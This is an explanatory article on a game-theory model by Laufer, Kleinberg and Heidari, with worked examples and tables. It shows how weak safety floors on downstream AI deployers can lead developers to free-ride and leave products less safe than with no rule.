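# Free-riding and minimal compliance when safety rules cover both AI developers and downstream deployers

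## Who does the safety work on an AI product, and how much they do without rules

Most AI products are the work of two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, and a downstream firm adapts it to one line of work and sells the result. Either firm can make the product safer, and each pays for its own safety work. The law can set a minimum level of safety work for one firm or both, and a minimum for one may change how much the other finds worth doing. A firm free-rides when it cuts its own safety effort because the other will make up for it, and it complies minimally when it does only what the law requires. Together, these two behaviors can leave a regulated product less safe than it would have been without any rule.

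### The division of the work

*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article in Fast Company Middle East by Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, uses the example of software that summarises physicians' clinical notes. A medical software company would probably start from a large developer's model and adapt it to the clinic. By then the developer has done its part of the safety work, which is to decide how to train the model, run general evaluations, build in safeguards and write the documentation. The medical company's part is to validate the software for clinical use, decide how to fine-tune the model (train it further on material from the field), arrange for people to review the output, and monitor errors.

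The two firms also have different information. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and has no way of knowing, for example, that the doctors on one ward read only the summary and never open the note beneath it. The medical company can learn this by visiting the ward, but it cannot easily identify weaknesses that came with the base model. Each firm can therefore do some safety work cheaply that the other can hardly do at all.

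One AI model is usually the basis for many downstream products. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, gives medical diagnostic systems and customer service chatbots for online shops as typical examples, and names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the developers behind them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, imagine a language model that healthcare providers, law firms and financial services all adapt, each with its own risks and costs. They compare the developer's model to a base camp from which each downstream firm climbs as much further as suits it.

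They define safety work as any investment that lowers the probability or severity of harm, and they measure harm as probability times severity. Halving the chance that a summary drops a drug allergy therefore counts as much as halving the damage when it does. Their examples include market research into unsafe uses, filters in the product, and training after the main run that keeps a model from producing harmful output. All of this goes into a single number for the product's safety, and a unit from the developer counts as much as a unit from the downstream firm. This is a strong simplification, because in the clinical example a careful ward trial would not obviously make up for a flaw in the base model.

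### Floors and the four regimes

A safety floor is a legal minimum for that number. Laufer and his co-authors write θ_G for the floor on the model that the developer hands over and θ_D for the floor on the finished product. The letters stand for "generalist" and "domain specialist", their names for the developer and the downstream firm. A low floor costs little to meet, and this is all that a "weak" rule means at this stage. Depending on which floors the regulator sets, the firms face one of four regimes:

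| Regime | Floors | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | θ_G = θ_D = 0 | Nothing |
| Developer only | θ_G = θ_D > 0 | The model must reach the floor before the developer hands it over |
| Downstream firm only | θ_G = 0, θ_D > 0 | The finished product must reach the floor |
| Both firms (layered regulation) | θ_D > θ_G > 0 | The model must reach one floor, and the finished product a higher one |

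In the developer-only line, θ_D is above zero even though the law doesn't regulate the downstream firm, because in this model that firm can add safety but never remove it. Once the developer meets its floor, the finished product meets it too, so a second floor at the same level requires nothing more of either firm. Real fine-tuning doesn't always fit this assumption. A footnote in the June 2025 revision of Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* acknowledges that work on performance can reduce a model's safety, especially when the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run).

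The floor θ_D applies to the total safety of the finished product, not to the amount the downstream firm adds. Suppose the law sets θ_D at 0.4. If the developer hands over a model with safety 0.25, the downstream firm has to add at least 0.15. If the developer hands over a model with safety 0.1, the downstream firm has to add at least 0.3. The rule therefore sets a minimum for the two firms' combined contributions and makes the downstream firm responsible for any shortfall.

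Either firm may abstain if taking part would lose it money, in which case no product reaches the market and both earn zero. So if a safety floor is too high for the downstream firm to meet without losing money, the developer earns nothing either.

### Where the model comes from

Laufer wrote the paper with Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University. Their earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024, examines a simpler question: how two firms that build a product in turn would share the revenue and the effort. Its model has no regulator, and the firms invest only in performance. In one illustration, the developer bargains for 80 per cent of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the downstream firm then raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, the developer takes 20 and the downstream firm 5.

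The first preprint of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), introduced safety and the regulator in March 2025. It begins with a game in which firms choose only safety, then adds performance as a second attribute. The June revision omits the simple game, as does the main text of the final article, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 July 2026. The simple game is still the best place to learn the mechanism, and its solution is part of the published one, as the case where a firm invests only in safety.

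The preprints differ from the published PNAS article in a few places. In their formal statement of the downstream firm's problem, both give θ_G as the floor the firm must meet, but the PNAS text gives θ_D, which the rest of the argument requires. The March preprint's introduction describes the developer-only regime as having θ_D at zero, though its simulations set the two floors equal, as the published article does throughout. The March version also has the firms always bargain over the revenue share after learning the floors, whereas the published version allows the share to be either bargained or given.

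Laufer and colleagues call their findings existence results, meaning proofs that certain incentives can produce a certain outcome, and they warn against reading them as policy prescriptions. The paper uses no data. The safety levels below are on an arbitrary scale, so a value of 0.5 does not correspond to any actual product.

### The game with safety alone

The game runs in four steps, as Laufer and colleagues set it out in the first preprint.

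1. The regulator announces the floors. Here both are zero.
2. The developer brings the model to safety β0 and pays c0·β0².
3. The downstream firm raises safety from β0 to β1 and pays c1·(β1 − β0)².
4. The product earns revenue r·β1. The developer receives the fraction δ of it, and the downstream firm receives the rest, 1 − δ.

Each firm's profit is its share of the revenue minus its own cost:

- Developer: δ·r·β1 − c0·β0²
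- Downstream firm: (1 − δ)·r·β1 − c1·(β1 − β0)²

Each firm's cost grows with the square of its contribution to safety, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost. The constants c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for each firm. The downstream firm's cost depends only on what it adds, so starting with a safer model doesn't change the cost of further improvement.

The constant r is what the market pays for one unit of safety, and it is the only reason either firm has to invest in safety when there is no rule. It is positive when, for example, hospitals will pay more for a summariser with fewer dangerous omissions. If customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, or do not care, r is zero and neither firm does any safety work.

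The developer moves first, but its best choice depends on how the downstream firm will respond. Game theorists therefore solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what the last mover would do in every situation it might face, then find the first mover's best choice given those responses. The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each firm wants to do what the solution assigns to it when its turn comes.

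The downstream firm comes last. It finds a model with safety β0 on its desk and has to decide how much to add. One more unit of safety brings it (1 − δ)·r in revenue. If it has already added an amount x, a further small unit costs it 2·c1·x. It goes on adding as long as the revenue exceeds the cost, and stops where they are equal:

x = (1 − δ)·r / 2c1

This formula does not include β0, so the downstream firm adds the same amount of safety however safe the developer made the model.

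Now the developer. It can foresee x, and it knows that x will not move. Every unit of safety it puts in therefore raises the finished product by one full unit and brings it δ·r, against a cost of 2·c0·β0 for the last unit. The two balance at

β0 = δ·r / 2c0

and the finished product reaches the sum of the two contributions, β1 = δr/2c0 + (1 − δ)r/2c1. This sum is the unregulated level.

In the first preprint's example, c0 = c1 = r = 1, so the firms are equally good at safety work, and they split the revenue evenly (δ = 1/2). The developer contributes 0.25 and the downstream firm adds 0.25, which brings the product's safety level to 0.5. Revenue is then 0.5, so each firm gets 0.25. Each has spent 0.25², or 0.0625, and keeps 0.1875 (3/16).

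Neither firm can earn more by changing only its own contribution. If the downstream firm added 0.35 instead of 0.25, its revenue would rise to 0.3, but its cost would rise to 0.1225, leaving it with 0.1775. Adding only 0.15 would also leave it with 0.1775. The developer may be tempted to do nothing and rely on the downstream firm, but that firm would still add only 0.25, so the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125.

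Without rules, neither firm free-rides in the strict sense of doing less because it expects the other to make up the difference, since the other would not. An earlier paper by Laufer and colleagues used "free-riding" differently, for a downstream firm that sells the model unchanged. That does not happen with these costs either, because the first small improvement costs almost nothing, so a downstream firm with any share of the revenue will add something. But a safety floor on the finished product makes the downstream firm's addition depend on what the developer left undone.

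### Why both firms stop short

The unregulated product is still less safe than the two firms themselves would like. Suppose the developer is at 0.25 and is considering 0.26. The extra 0.01 of safety would raise revenue by 0.01 and cost the developer 0.0051, so the two firms together would gain. But half of the new revenue would go to the downstream firm, which pays none of that cost. The developer would receive only 0.005, slightly less than it spends, so it stays at 0.25. The downstream firm stops for the same reason when its turn comes.

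A single owner of both businesses would keep the whole 0.01 and have each business continue investing until the last unit cost as much as it earned. In the example, that happens at 0.5 for each, and the finished product would reach 1.

| | Two separate firms, no rules | Highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Downstream firm's contribution | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.5 | 1 |
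| Revenue | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total cost | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Joint profit | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Profit of each firm, with an even split | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Raising the product's safety from 0.5 to 1 quadruples costs and only doubles revenue, yet joint profit rises by a third. Joint profit peaks at safety 1. If both firms went up to 0.75 each, the product would reach 1.5 and joint profit would fall back to 0.375, the same as at 0.5. When Laufer and colleagues simulated a grid of floors with performance included, joint profit was also highest with the developer at 0.5 and the finished product at 1.

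The shortfall occurs whether or not the firms are equally efficient. With these cost functions, each firm's share of the revenue equals the fraction it contributes of the amount that would maximize joint profit. A developer with 80 per cent of the revenue does 80 per cent of what a single owner would have it do, and its partner does 20 per cent. Since the shares must add up to one, no split gives both firms the full incentive. In the example, the split does not affect the safety of the product. Moving the developer's share, δ, from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its contribution to 0.4 and lowers the downstream firm's to 0.1, so the sum is still 0.5. Joint profit falls to 0.33 because the developer is now doing expensive units of safety work that the downstream firm could do more cheaply.

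Bargaining over the revenue split can help somewhat when the firms' costs differ. Suppose the downstream firm can do safety work at half the developer's cost (c0 = 1, c1 = 1/2) and the developer can dictate terms. Under the formula in *Fine-Tuning Games*, the developer still keeps only two thirds of the revenue and gives the rest to the downstream firm.

Sharing revenue earns it 1/3, whereas keeping everything would earn it 1/4, because a partner with no revenue adds no safety. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which shares revenue with outside iPhone software developers and ends up with a better product and higher profits. But even with revenue sharing, safety reaches only 2/3, while a single owner with the same costs would raise it to 1.5.

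The same paper also derives the split that maximizes the firms' combined profit, δ = c1/(c0 + c1), and calls it the "vertical monopoly" solution. The name can mislead because, although a common owner would choose this split, each firm still chooses its investment based only on its own profit. In the running example, the formula gives one half, the split the firms already had, so the product stays at 0.5.

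The size of the shortfall depends on how costs rise with contributions. *Fine-Tuning Games* also solves the game for powers other than the square. It models performance, but the same algebra applies to safety. If costs rise with the cube of the contribution and everything else in the example stays the same, each firm contributes about 0.41 and the product reaches 0.82. That is about 71 per cent of the joint-profit level of 1.15, instead of half. Steeper costs leave a single owner less to gain from contributing more, so the two separate firms fall less far short. The shortfall arises because the firms share revenue, but the exact factor of one half comes from the quadratic costs.

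A promise between the firms to do more would not hold, because the downstream firm moves last, after the developer has spent its money. The downstream firm would then earn more by going back to 0.25 than by keeping its word, so a developer that foresees this will not raise its own contribution.

A safety level of 1 is best for the two firms, but there is no reason to think it is best for everyone else. Harm to a patient from a bad summary enters these equations only to the extent that hospitals pay more for a product that injures fewer patients. Laufer and colleagues noted in the earlier paper that a proper measure of social welfare would have to weigh the producers' interests against those of consumers and outsiders affected by the technology, but they did not try to define one. If much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the purchase, the right level of safety is above 1, and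 the unregulated level of 0.5 is further below it than the firms' own accounts would show.

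## A safety floor on only one of the two firms

A regulator has a reason to step in because the unregulated product is less safe than even the two firms would like. It could start with the downstream firm, which is one of the last to influence the product before customers use it. The regulator would set a safety floor θ_D on the finished product and no floor on the developer (θ_G = 0). In the running example, the two firms have the same costs and split revenue evenly, and the product's safety is 0.5 without any rule.

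### How the downstream firm responds

The downstream firm still moves last and still finds a model with safety β0 on its desk. Left to itself it adds (1 − δ)r/2c1, which is 0.25 in the example. If that takes the product past the floor, the law changes nothing. If it doesn't, the firm has to add more, and it stops exactly at the floor, because each further unit would cost more than it earns. The finished product's safety is therefore

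β1 = max(θ_D, β0 + (1 − δ)r / 2c1)

Suppose the floor is 0.4 and the downstream firm would add 0.25 to a model's safety without it. A model that arrives with safety 0.25 becomes a product with safety 0.5, which is above the floor. A model that arrives at 0.1 would reach only 0.35, so the firm adds 0.3 instead and just meets the floor, which is minimal compliance.

The firm can also leave the market. A product that just meets the floor brings it (1 − δ)·r·θ_D in revenue and costs it c1·(θ_D − β0)². It stays as long as the revenue covers the cost, which means as long as

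β0 ≥ θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D / c1)

For every floor up to 0.5 in the example, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the downstream firm would accept a model on which the developer had done no safety work and do all the safety work itself. By assumption, a firm that exactly breaks even stays in, and no firm breaks the law.

### Why the developer does less

The developer can work all of this out before it invests. With a floor of 0.4, its choices look like this:

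| Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.1850 | 0.1625 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.1775 | 0.1375 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.1900 | 0.1100 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |

Cutting its safety contribution from 0.25 to 0.15 costs the developer money, just as it would without a rule, because the product becomes less safe and brings in less revenue. Below 0.15 the floor binds, and the downstream firm has to supply every unit the developer withholds. The product's safety therefore stays at 0.4 and the developer's revenue at 0.2, while the developer's costs keep falling. It then has no reason to stop before zero, where it makes more profit than it did at 0.25.

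This is free-riding in the strict sense, which was not possible without the floor. According to Laufer and colleagues, the developer always wanted the downstream firm to do more safety work but had no way to make it do so until the law provided one. Yildirim quotes Laufer as calling the regulation "a tool for the general provider to offload the safety burden" and writes that the developer might spend less on things like third-party audits.

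Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East uses an analogy from food safety. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their large suppliers, a supplier can relax its own quality control because the food will be checked again before it is served. The argument depends on the restaurant's inspection catching what the supplier missed. In the game, the downstream firm can always make up for safety work the developer skips, because a unit of safety has the same effect whichever firm provides it. A developer would have less reason to skip that work if the downstream firm couldn't repair flaws in the base model.

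The developer must also know about the floor before it finishes its model. Laufer and colleagues attribute the effect to the developer's awareness of the requirement on the downstream firm. A law passed after the model is finished cannot change the safety work on that model, though it can change the work on the next one.

### When the floor backfires

The developer's profit has two peaks, one at a contribution of 0.25 and one at zero. Profit at the first peak stays at 0.1875 as the regulator raises the floor, θ_D. Profit at the second is half the floor, because a developer that contributes nothing has no costs and takes half the revenue from a product that just meets the law. The second peak overtakes the first when θ_D passes 0.375, and the developer's contribution drops straight from 0.25 to zero.

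| Floor θ_D | Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Just above 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.0469 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2250 | 0.0225 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
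| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0 |

Laufer and colleagues say that a rule backfires when it leaves total safety investment lower than it would have been with no rule. Here that happens for every floor between 0.375 and 0.5. The loss is greatest at the bottom of the range, where the product is 25 per cent less safe than it would have been. These floors are "weak" in the sense that the unregulated product already satisfied them, so a regulator could easily regard one as a harmless formality that writes existing practice into law.

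At the switching point, the developer cuts its contribution to safety by 0.25 and the downstream firm raises its own by only 0.125, so the product becomes less safe. Yet the downstream firm's safety spending rises from 0.0625 to about 0.14, more than the two firms used to spend together, because each further unit of safety costs more than the last and one firm now provides all of it. The downstream firm loses three quarters of its profit, while the developer loses nothing at the switching point and gains beyond it.

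A regulator could detect the loss only by comparing the product with the unregulated one. The regulated firm would be complying with the law and working harder than before. Raising the floor from 0.4 to 0.45 would also make the product safer by the same amount, which would look like further success.

### The theorem

In 2025, Laufer and colleagues proved that, with quadratic costs, for every revenue share δ strictly between 0 and 1, at least one floor on the downstream firm below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. In the game with safety alone, the only other requirement is that the market pays something for safety (r > 0), so backfiring does not depend on equal costs or an even split.

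1. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it. The search can therefore concentrate on lower floors.

2. With a lower floor, the firms can still do exactly what they did before. So the developer will change its behavior only if it finds something better. Any outcome in which the product ends up above the floor was already available without the rule, and the developer had already passed it over. The only new possibilities are those in which the downstream firm complies minimally. If the developer prefers one of them, the product sits at the floor, which is below the unregulated level, and the rule has backfired.

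3. Among the outcomes with minimal compliance, the developer's revenue is always the same, δ·r·θ_D. It therefore prefers the one that costs it least, which is the smallest β0 that keeps the downstream firm in the market. This is either zero or the exit threshold θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c1), whichever is larger.

4. Now put the floor a tiny amount ε below the unregulated level. By letting the product fall to the floor, the developer loses δ·r·ε in revenue, and this loss can be as small as one likes. The saving in cost does not shrink with it. Without a rule the downstream firm was making a profit, so it can take on noticeably more work before it would rather leave, and the developer can cut its own contribution by that much. For a small enough ε, the saving is larger than the loss.

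The last step fails if δ is 0, because the developer contributes nothing and so has nothing to cut. It also fails if δ is 1, because the downstream firm has no revenue to pay for extra work.

When the developer can cut all the way to zero, it does so at a point δr/4c0 below the unregulated level. In the example, that point is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, as before.

The theorem guarantees that some weak floor backfires. Laufer and colleagues leave for future work how wide the range of such floors is and how much they reduce safety, but in the safety-only game the formulas above give both. With equal costs, the upper end of the range is always 0.5, while the lower end depends on the revenue share.

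| Developer's share δ | Lowest floor that backfires | Largest loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 35% |

A developer with a large share of revenue does most of the safety work when there is no rule, so it has more work to withdraw. The pattern reverses only when its share is close to 1, because a partner with almost no revenue can't afford to replace much of that work.

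The developer's costs matter in a similar way. If safety work costs the developer half as much as in the example (c0 = 1/2), the unregulated product reaches 0.75, and floors between 0.5 and 0.75 backfire, with a loss of up to a third. If it costs the developer twice as much (c0 = 2), the unregulated level is 0.375 and the largest loss is about 17 per cent. In these cases, the loss is greatest when the developer could provide safety more cheaply than the deployer, which is also when the developer's contribution is hardest to replace.

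The shape of the cost curve also changes the size of the effect. With the cubic costs mentioned earlier, the unregulated product reaches about 0.82, floors of about 0.68 or higher backfire, and the worst loss falls from a quarter to a sixth.

### Floors above the unregulated level

A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer because the law then requires more safety than the market would have delivered. But the developer can still leave its partner as much of the work as the exit threshold allows. If the developer hands over too little, there will be no product to share revenue from.

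With a floor of 0.8, the downstream firm's half of the revenue is 0.4, which pays for an addition of at most about 0.63. The developer supplies the remaining 0.17 or so, less than the 0.25 it supplied with no rule, and earns 0.37, about twice what it earned before. The downstream firm earns nothing, so total profit is also about 0.37, almost exactly what the two firms made together without regulation.

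As the floor rises further, the developer still contributes just enough to keep the downstream firm in business, and it doesn't return to its old contribution of 0.25 until the floor reaches about 0.93. With a floor of 1, the developer contributes 0.29 and earns 0.41, while the downstream firm still earns nothing. At a floor of 2, the developer's profit also falls to zero, and above that the product is no longer viable.

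In this model, a strong floor on the downstream firm alone works if the only test is the safety of the product. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because a real company would not sell clinical software if it expected to earn nothing. The developer would presumably have to leave it some margin, by contributing more or by taking a smaller share. This raises the question of whether the two firms could prevent the damage by renegotiating.

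### Letting the firms bargain

So far, the revenue share δ has been fixed. If the firms can choose it after they learn the floor and before either invests, they might pick a share that keeps the developer investing.

The first preprint works through an example with a floor of 0.49. If the developer's share of revenue stayed at one half, the developer would contribute nothing and joint profit would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. Joint profit is highest at δ = 0.8775, which leaves the downstream firm with 12.25 per cent of the revenue. This gives more revenue to the firm that was free-riding, but it also gets that firm to contribute. With so small a share, the downstream firm can afford to add only 0.245, half of what the law requires, so the developer has to supply the other half. Splitting the work evenly keeps costs down, and joint profit recovers to 0.37. The product's safety level is still 0.49,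 below the unregulated 0.5, so the floor backfires even when the firms choose the share that maximises their joint profit.

The preprint supports this result by comparing the developer's profit at δ = 0.8775 with its profit at δ = 0.5 in the unregulated game. Because those are two different shares, a better test is whether some other share would keep the product at 0.5 and earn the firms more together. With a floor of 0.49, the developer sticks to its unregulated behavior only if its share is about 4 per cent or less, or extremely close to 100 per cent. At about 4 per cent, the downstream firm does nearly all the work and joint profit is only 0.27. Shares near 100 per cent earn the firms even less, so the preprint's conclusion holds.

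Bargaining does prevent the damage when the floor is lower. With a floor of 0.4, the firms need only reduce the developer's share from 50 to 40 per cent. The developer then contributes 0.2 and the downstream firm adds 0.3, so the product's safety stays at 0.5. Joint profit is 0.37, compared with 0.32 for the best arrangement that lets safety fall to the floor.

The firms are indifferent between the two kinds of arrangement when the floor is about 0.44. With a lower floor, they keep the product's safety at the unregulated level, and with a floor between 0.44 and 0.5, they let it fall to the floor. Bargaining for joint profit therefore narrows the range of floors that backfire from 0.375–0.5 to about 0.44–0.5 and cuts the largest loss of safety from 25 to 12 per cent. None of the papers gives these figures, which come from solving the safety-only game for every possible share.

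Joint profit is a questionable goal for the downstream firm, which earns nothing at δ = 0.8775 and would have little reason to sign unless the developer paid it separately. The game has no such payments, so Laufer and colleagues also tried Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the two profits, and egalitarian bargaining, which maximizes the smaller profit. Their 49,686 simulated games, which include performance as well as safety, contained at least one combination of floors that backfired under each of the three bargaining rules.

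In the safety-only game with a floor of 0.49, both of these rules lead to δ = 0.255. The downstream firm provides all the safety and keeps about three quarters of the revenue, and each firm earns about 0.125. A fairer split doesn't remove the problem either, since the same kind of calculation as before shows that the backfiring range starts at about 0.43 under egalitarian bargaining and 0.47 under Nash bargaining.

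The difficulty is that the share δ both divides the money and determines how much each firm wants to invest. Near the top of the range, any share that would keep the developer from free-riding is so lopsided that the firms lose more from it than they gain.

### A floor on the developer alone

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor θ_G on the model that the developer hands over and asks nothing further of the downstream firm. The developer contributes whichever is larger, the floor or the amount it would have chosen anyway:

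β0 = max(θ_G, δr / 2c0)

The downstream firm then adds its usual (1 − δ)r/2c1, however safe the model already is. In the example, a floor below 0.25 has no effect. Above 0.25, each unit of safety that the law adds to the model makes the finished product one unit safer.

| Floor θ_G | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
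| None, or up to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1850 | 0.2125 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.1650 | 0.2625 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.0650 | 0.3625 |

A safety floor of 0.4 on the developer results in a product with a safety level of 0.65, while the same floor on the downstream firm results in a level of 0.4. Laufer and colleagues likewise report that backfiring does not occur when the regulator targets only the developer, but can occur when floors apply to both firms.

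The order of moves explains the difference. The developer invests first, so it can invest less and leave a shortfall that the law requires the downstream firm to make up. The downstream firm moves last, so nobody can make up a shortfall it leaves. It benefits from the developer's extra work, because it shares the revenue and pays none of the cost, but it cannot increase that benefit by contributing less.

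The two firms would therefore want different laws. A floor of 0.45 on the downstream firm raises the developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.225 and makes the product less safe. A floor of 0.3 on the developer lowers the developer's profit by 0.0025, raises the downstream firm's profit by 0.025 and makes the product safer. If developers saw their position as this model describes it, they would have a financial reason to argue that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than AI models.

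If the safety floor for the developer is set above about 0.68, the developer would lose money and withdraw, so with an even revenue split the floor can raise the product's safety to about 0.93 at most. The one-for-one gain also depends on the downstream firm adding the same amount of safety whatever the developer does. The firm does so because the market is assumed to pay the same for every unit of safety, and the cost of adding a unit is assumed not to depend on how safe the base model already is. In economic models where a safer base model leads the downstream firm to add less, the finished product gains less safety than the floor requires the developer to add.

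## When floors on both firms leave safety at or below the unregulated level

When only one firm faces a floor, safety can fall only if that firm is the downstream one. Laufer and colleagues report that floors on both firms can also backfire, even though the developer can no longer hand over a model with no safety work in it. They publish no formula for when this happens, so the conditions and figures below come from solving their safety-only game with both floors in place.

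### The developer's choice under two floors

Suppose the developer's floor θ_G is below what the developer contributes without rules (0.25 in the running example), and the product floor θ_D is below the unregulated safety level (0.5). Both firms already comply, so neither has to change its behavior.

The developer's only serious alternative is to cut its contribution to θ_G and leave the downstream firm to bring the product up to θ_D. As with a product floor alone, a smaller cut is never in the developer's interest.

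Write B0 for the developer's unregulated contribution and B1 for the unregulated level of the product. Cutting to θ_G saves the developer c0·(B0² − θ_G²) in costs. It also loses the developer its share of the revenue on the safety that disappears, δ·r·(B1 − θ_D). The developer makes the cut when the saving is larger:

c0·(B0² − θ_G²) > δ·r·(B1 − θ_D)

Whenever this holds and θ_D is below B1, the product ends up exactly at θ_D and the rule has backfired.

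The downstream firm's option to leave can keep the developer from cutting safety all the way to θ_G. As before, the downstream firm abandons a model that arrives with less safety than θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c1). If this exit threshold is higher than θ_G, it replaces θ_G in the formula, because a developer that cut safety any further would earn nothing.

In the running example, the threshold is zero or negative for every θ_D up to 0.5, so θ_G is always the limit. If the developer instead takes 90 per cent of the revenue and θ_D is 0.45, the downstream firm leaves unless the model arrives with a safety level of at least 0.24. A legal floor of 0.1 or 0.2 on the developer would then have no effect, since the developer already supplies more than that to keep the downstream firm from leaving. The square root in the threshold explains why Laufer and colleagues expect parts of the backfiring region's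 boundary to require higher-order polynomials.

### How much a developer floor helps

With the example's numbers, the condition becomes 0.0625 − θ_G² > 0.5·(0.5 − θ_D), which simplifies to

θ_D > 3/8 + 2θ_G²

Safety therefore falls when θ_D lies between 3/8 + 2θ_G² and 1/2.

| Developer's floor θ_G | Product floors θ_D that backfire | Width of the range | Largest loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
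| 0 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.395 to 0.5 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.455 to 0.5 | 0.045 | 9% |
| 0.25 | None | 0 | None |

A low developer floor helps little. A floor of 0.1 is 40 per cent of what the developer would do anyway, but it removes only 16 per cent of the range. As long as θ_G is the limit, the fraction removed is the square of θ_G/B0. This is because costs are quadratic, so the last units of safety cost the most, and a low floor lets the developer drop them. By going from 0.25 down to 0.1, the developer still avoids 84 per cent of its safety costs.

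The range vanishes at a developer floor of 0.25 because the downstream firm always adds at least 0.25 voluntarily, so the product reaches at least 0.5 whatever the downstream floor is. A developer floor at or above B0 therefore rules out backfiring at every level of θ_D, provided that both firms stay in the market.

The gap between the two floors matters more than the height of either. If θ_D − θ_G is no larger than what the downstream firm would add anyway, the product floor never forces that firm to do extra work, so the developer has nothing to pass on. Laufer and colleagues warn about weak rules aimed "predominantly" at the downstream firm, and the size of the gap gives that word a more exact meaning. Suppose a regulator sets each floor at 80 per cent of existing practice, or 0.2 for the model and 0.4 for the product. The gap is 0.2, the downstream firm would add 0.25 anyway, and nothing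 changes. In this game, weak floors set at the same fraction of B0 and B1 never backfire. They do backfire when the product floor is 92 per cent of existing practice and the model floor is only 80 per cent.

The revenue split also affects how strict a given developer floor is. If the developer takes 80 per cent of the revenue, it contributes 0.4 without any rules, so a floor of 0.2 is only half of what it would contribute anyway. Product floors from 0.35 to 0.5 then backfire, lowering safety by up to 30 per cent. The same θ_G nearly eliminates the range of product floors that backfire under an even split, but leaves most of that range in place here.

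### Full compliance with a less safe product

Consider θ_G = 0.2 and θ_D = 0.46 with an even split. These are the 80 and 92 per cent just mentioned. The developer's main options are:

| Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.1871 | 0.1775 |
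| 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.1859 | 0.1675 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.1900 | 0.1624 |

The developer picks the last line. Its costs fall by 0.0225, from 0.0625 to 0.04, and its revenue falls by 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23, so it gains 0.0025. The downstream firm does slightly more work for less revenue and is 0.0251 worse off. Both firms obey the law exactly, but the product is 8 per cent less safe than it would be without the law.

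If the only floor were 0.46 on the downstream firm, the developer would contribute nothing, the downstream firm would add 0.46, and the product would also end up at 0.46. Adding the developer floor of 0.2 therefore makes the product no safer for patients, but it raises the downstream firm's profit from 0.018 to 0.162 and roughly halves the total cost of the safety work. A downstream industry would have good reason to welcome such a floor.

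Near this point, very small changes in the floors can matter a great deal, and a regulator who raises the product floor in cautious steps can make the product less safe. If the regulator raises θ_G from 0.20 to 0.21, cutting safety no longer saves the developer enough, so it returns to 0.25 and the product returns to 0.5. If the regulator instead starts with floors of 0.20 and 0.45, which change nothing, and raises the product floor to 0.46, the product's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.46.

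The firms could also restore safety to 0.5 by changing how they split the revenue. If the developer accepted 48 per cent instead of 50, it would no longer gain from the cut. It would contribute 0.24 and the downstream firm would add 0.26. The downstream firm would be 0.03 better off than under the even split, but the developer would be about 0.008 worse off, so it would probably want a payment from the downstream firm, which a real contract could include.

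### Three outcomes that look alike

The same developer floor can go with three quite different results, depending on θ_D. Here θ_G is 0.1 throughout.

| Product floor θ_D | Developer contributes | Downstream firm adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.1900 | 0.1100 |
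| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.2400 | 0.0900 |

With θ_D at 0.3, the floors change nothing. With θ_D at 0.4, they make the product 20 per cent less safe.

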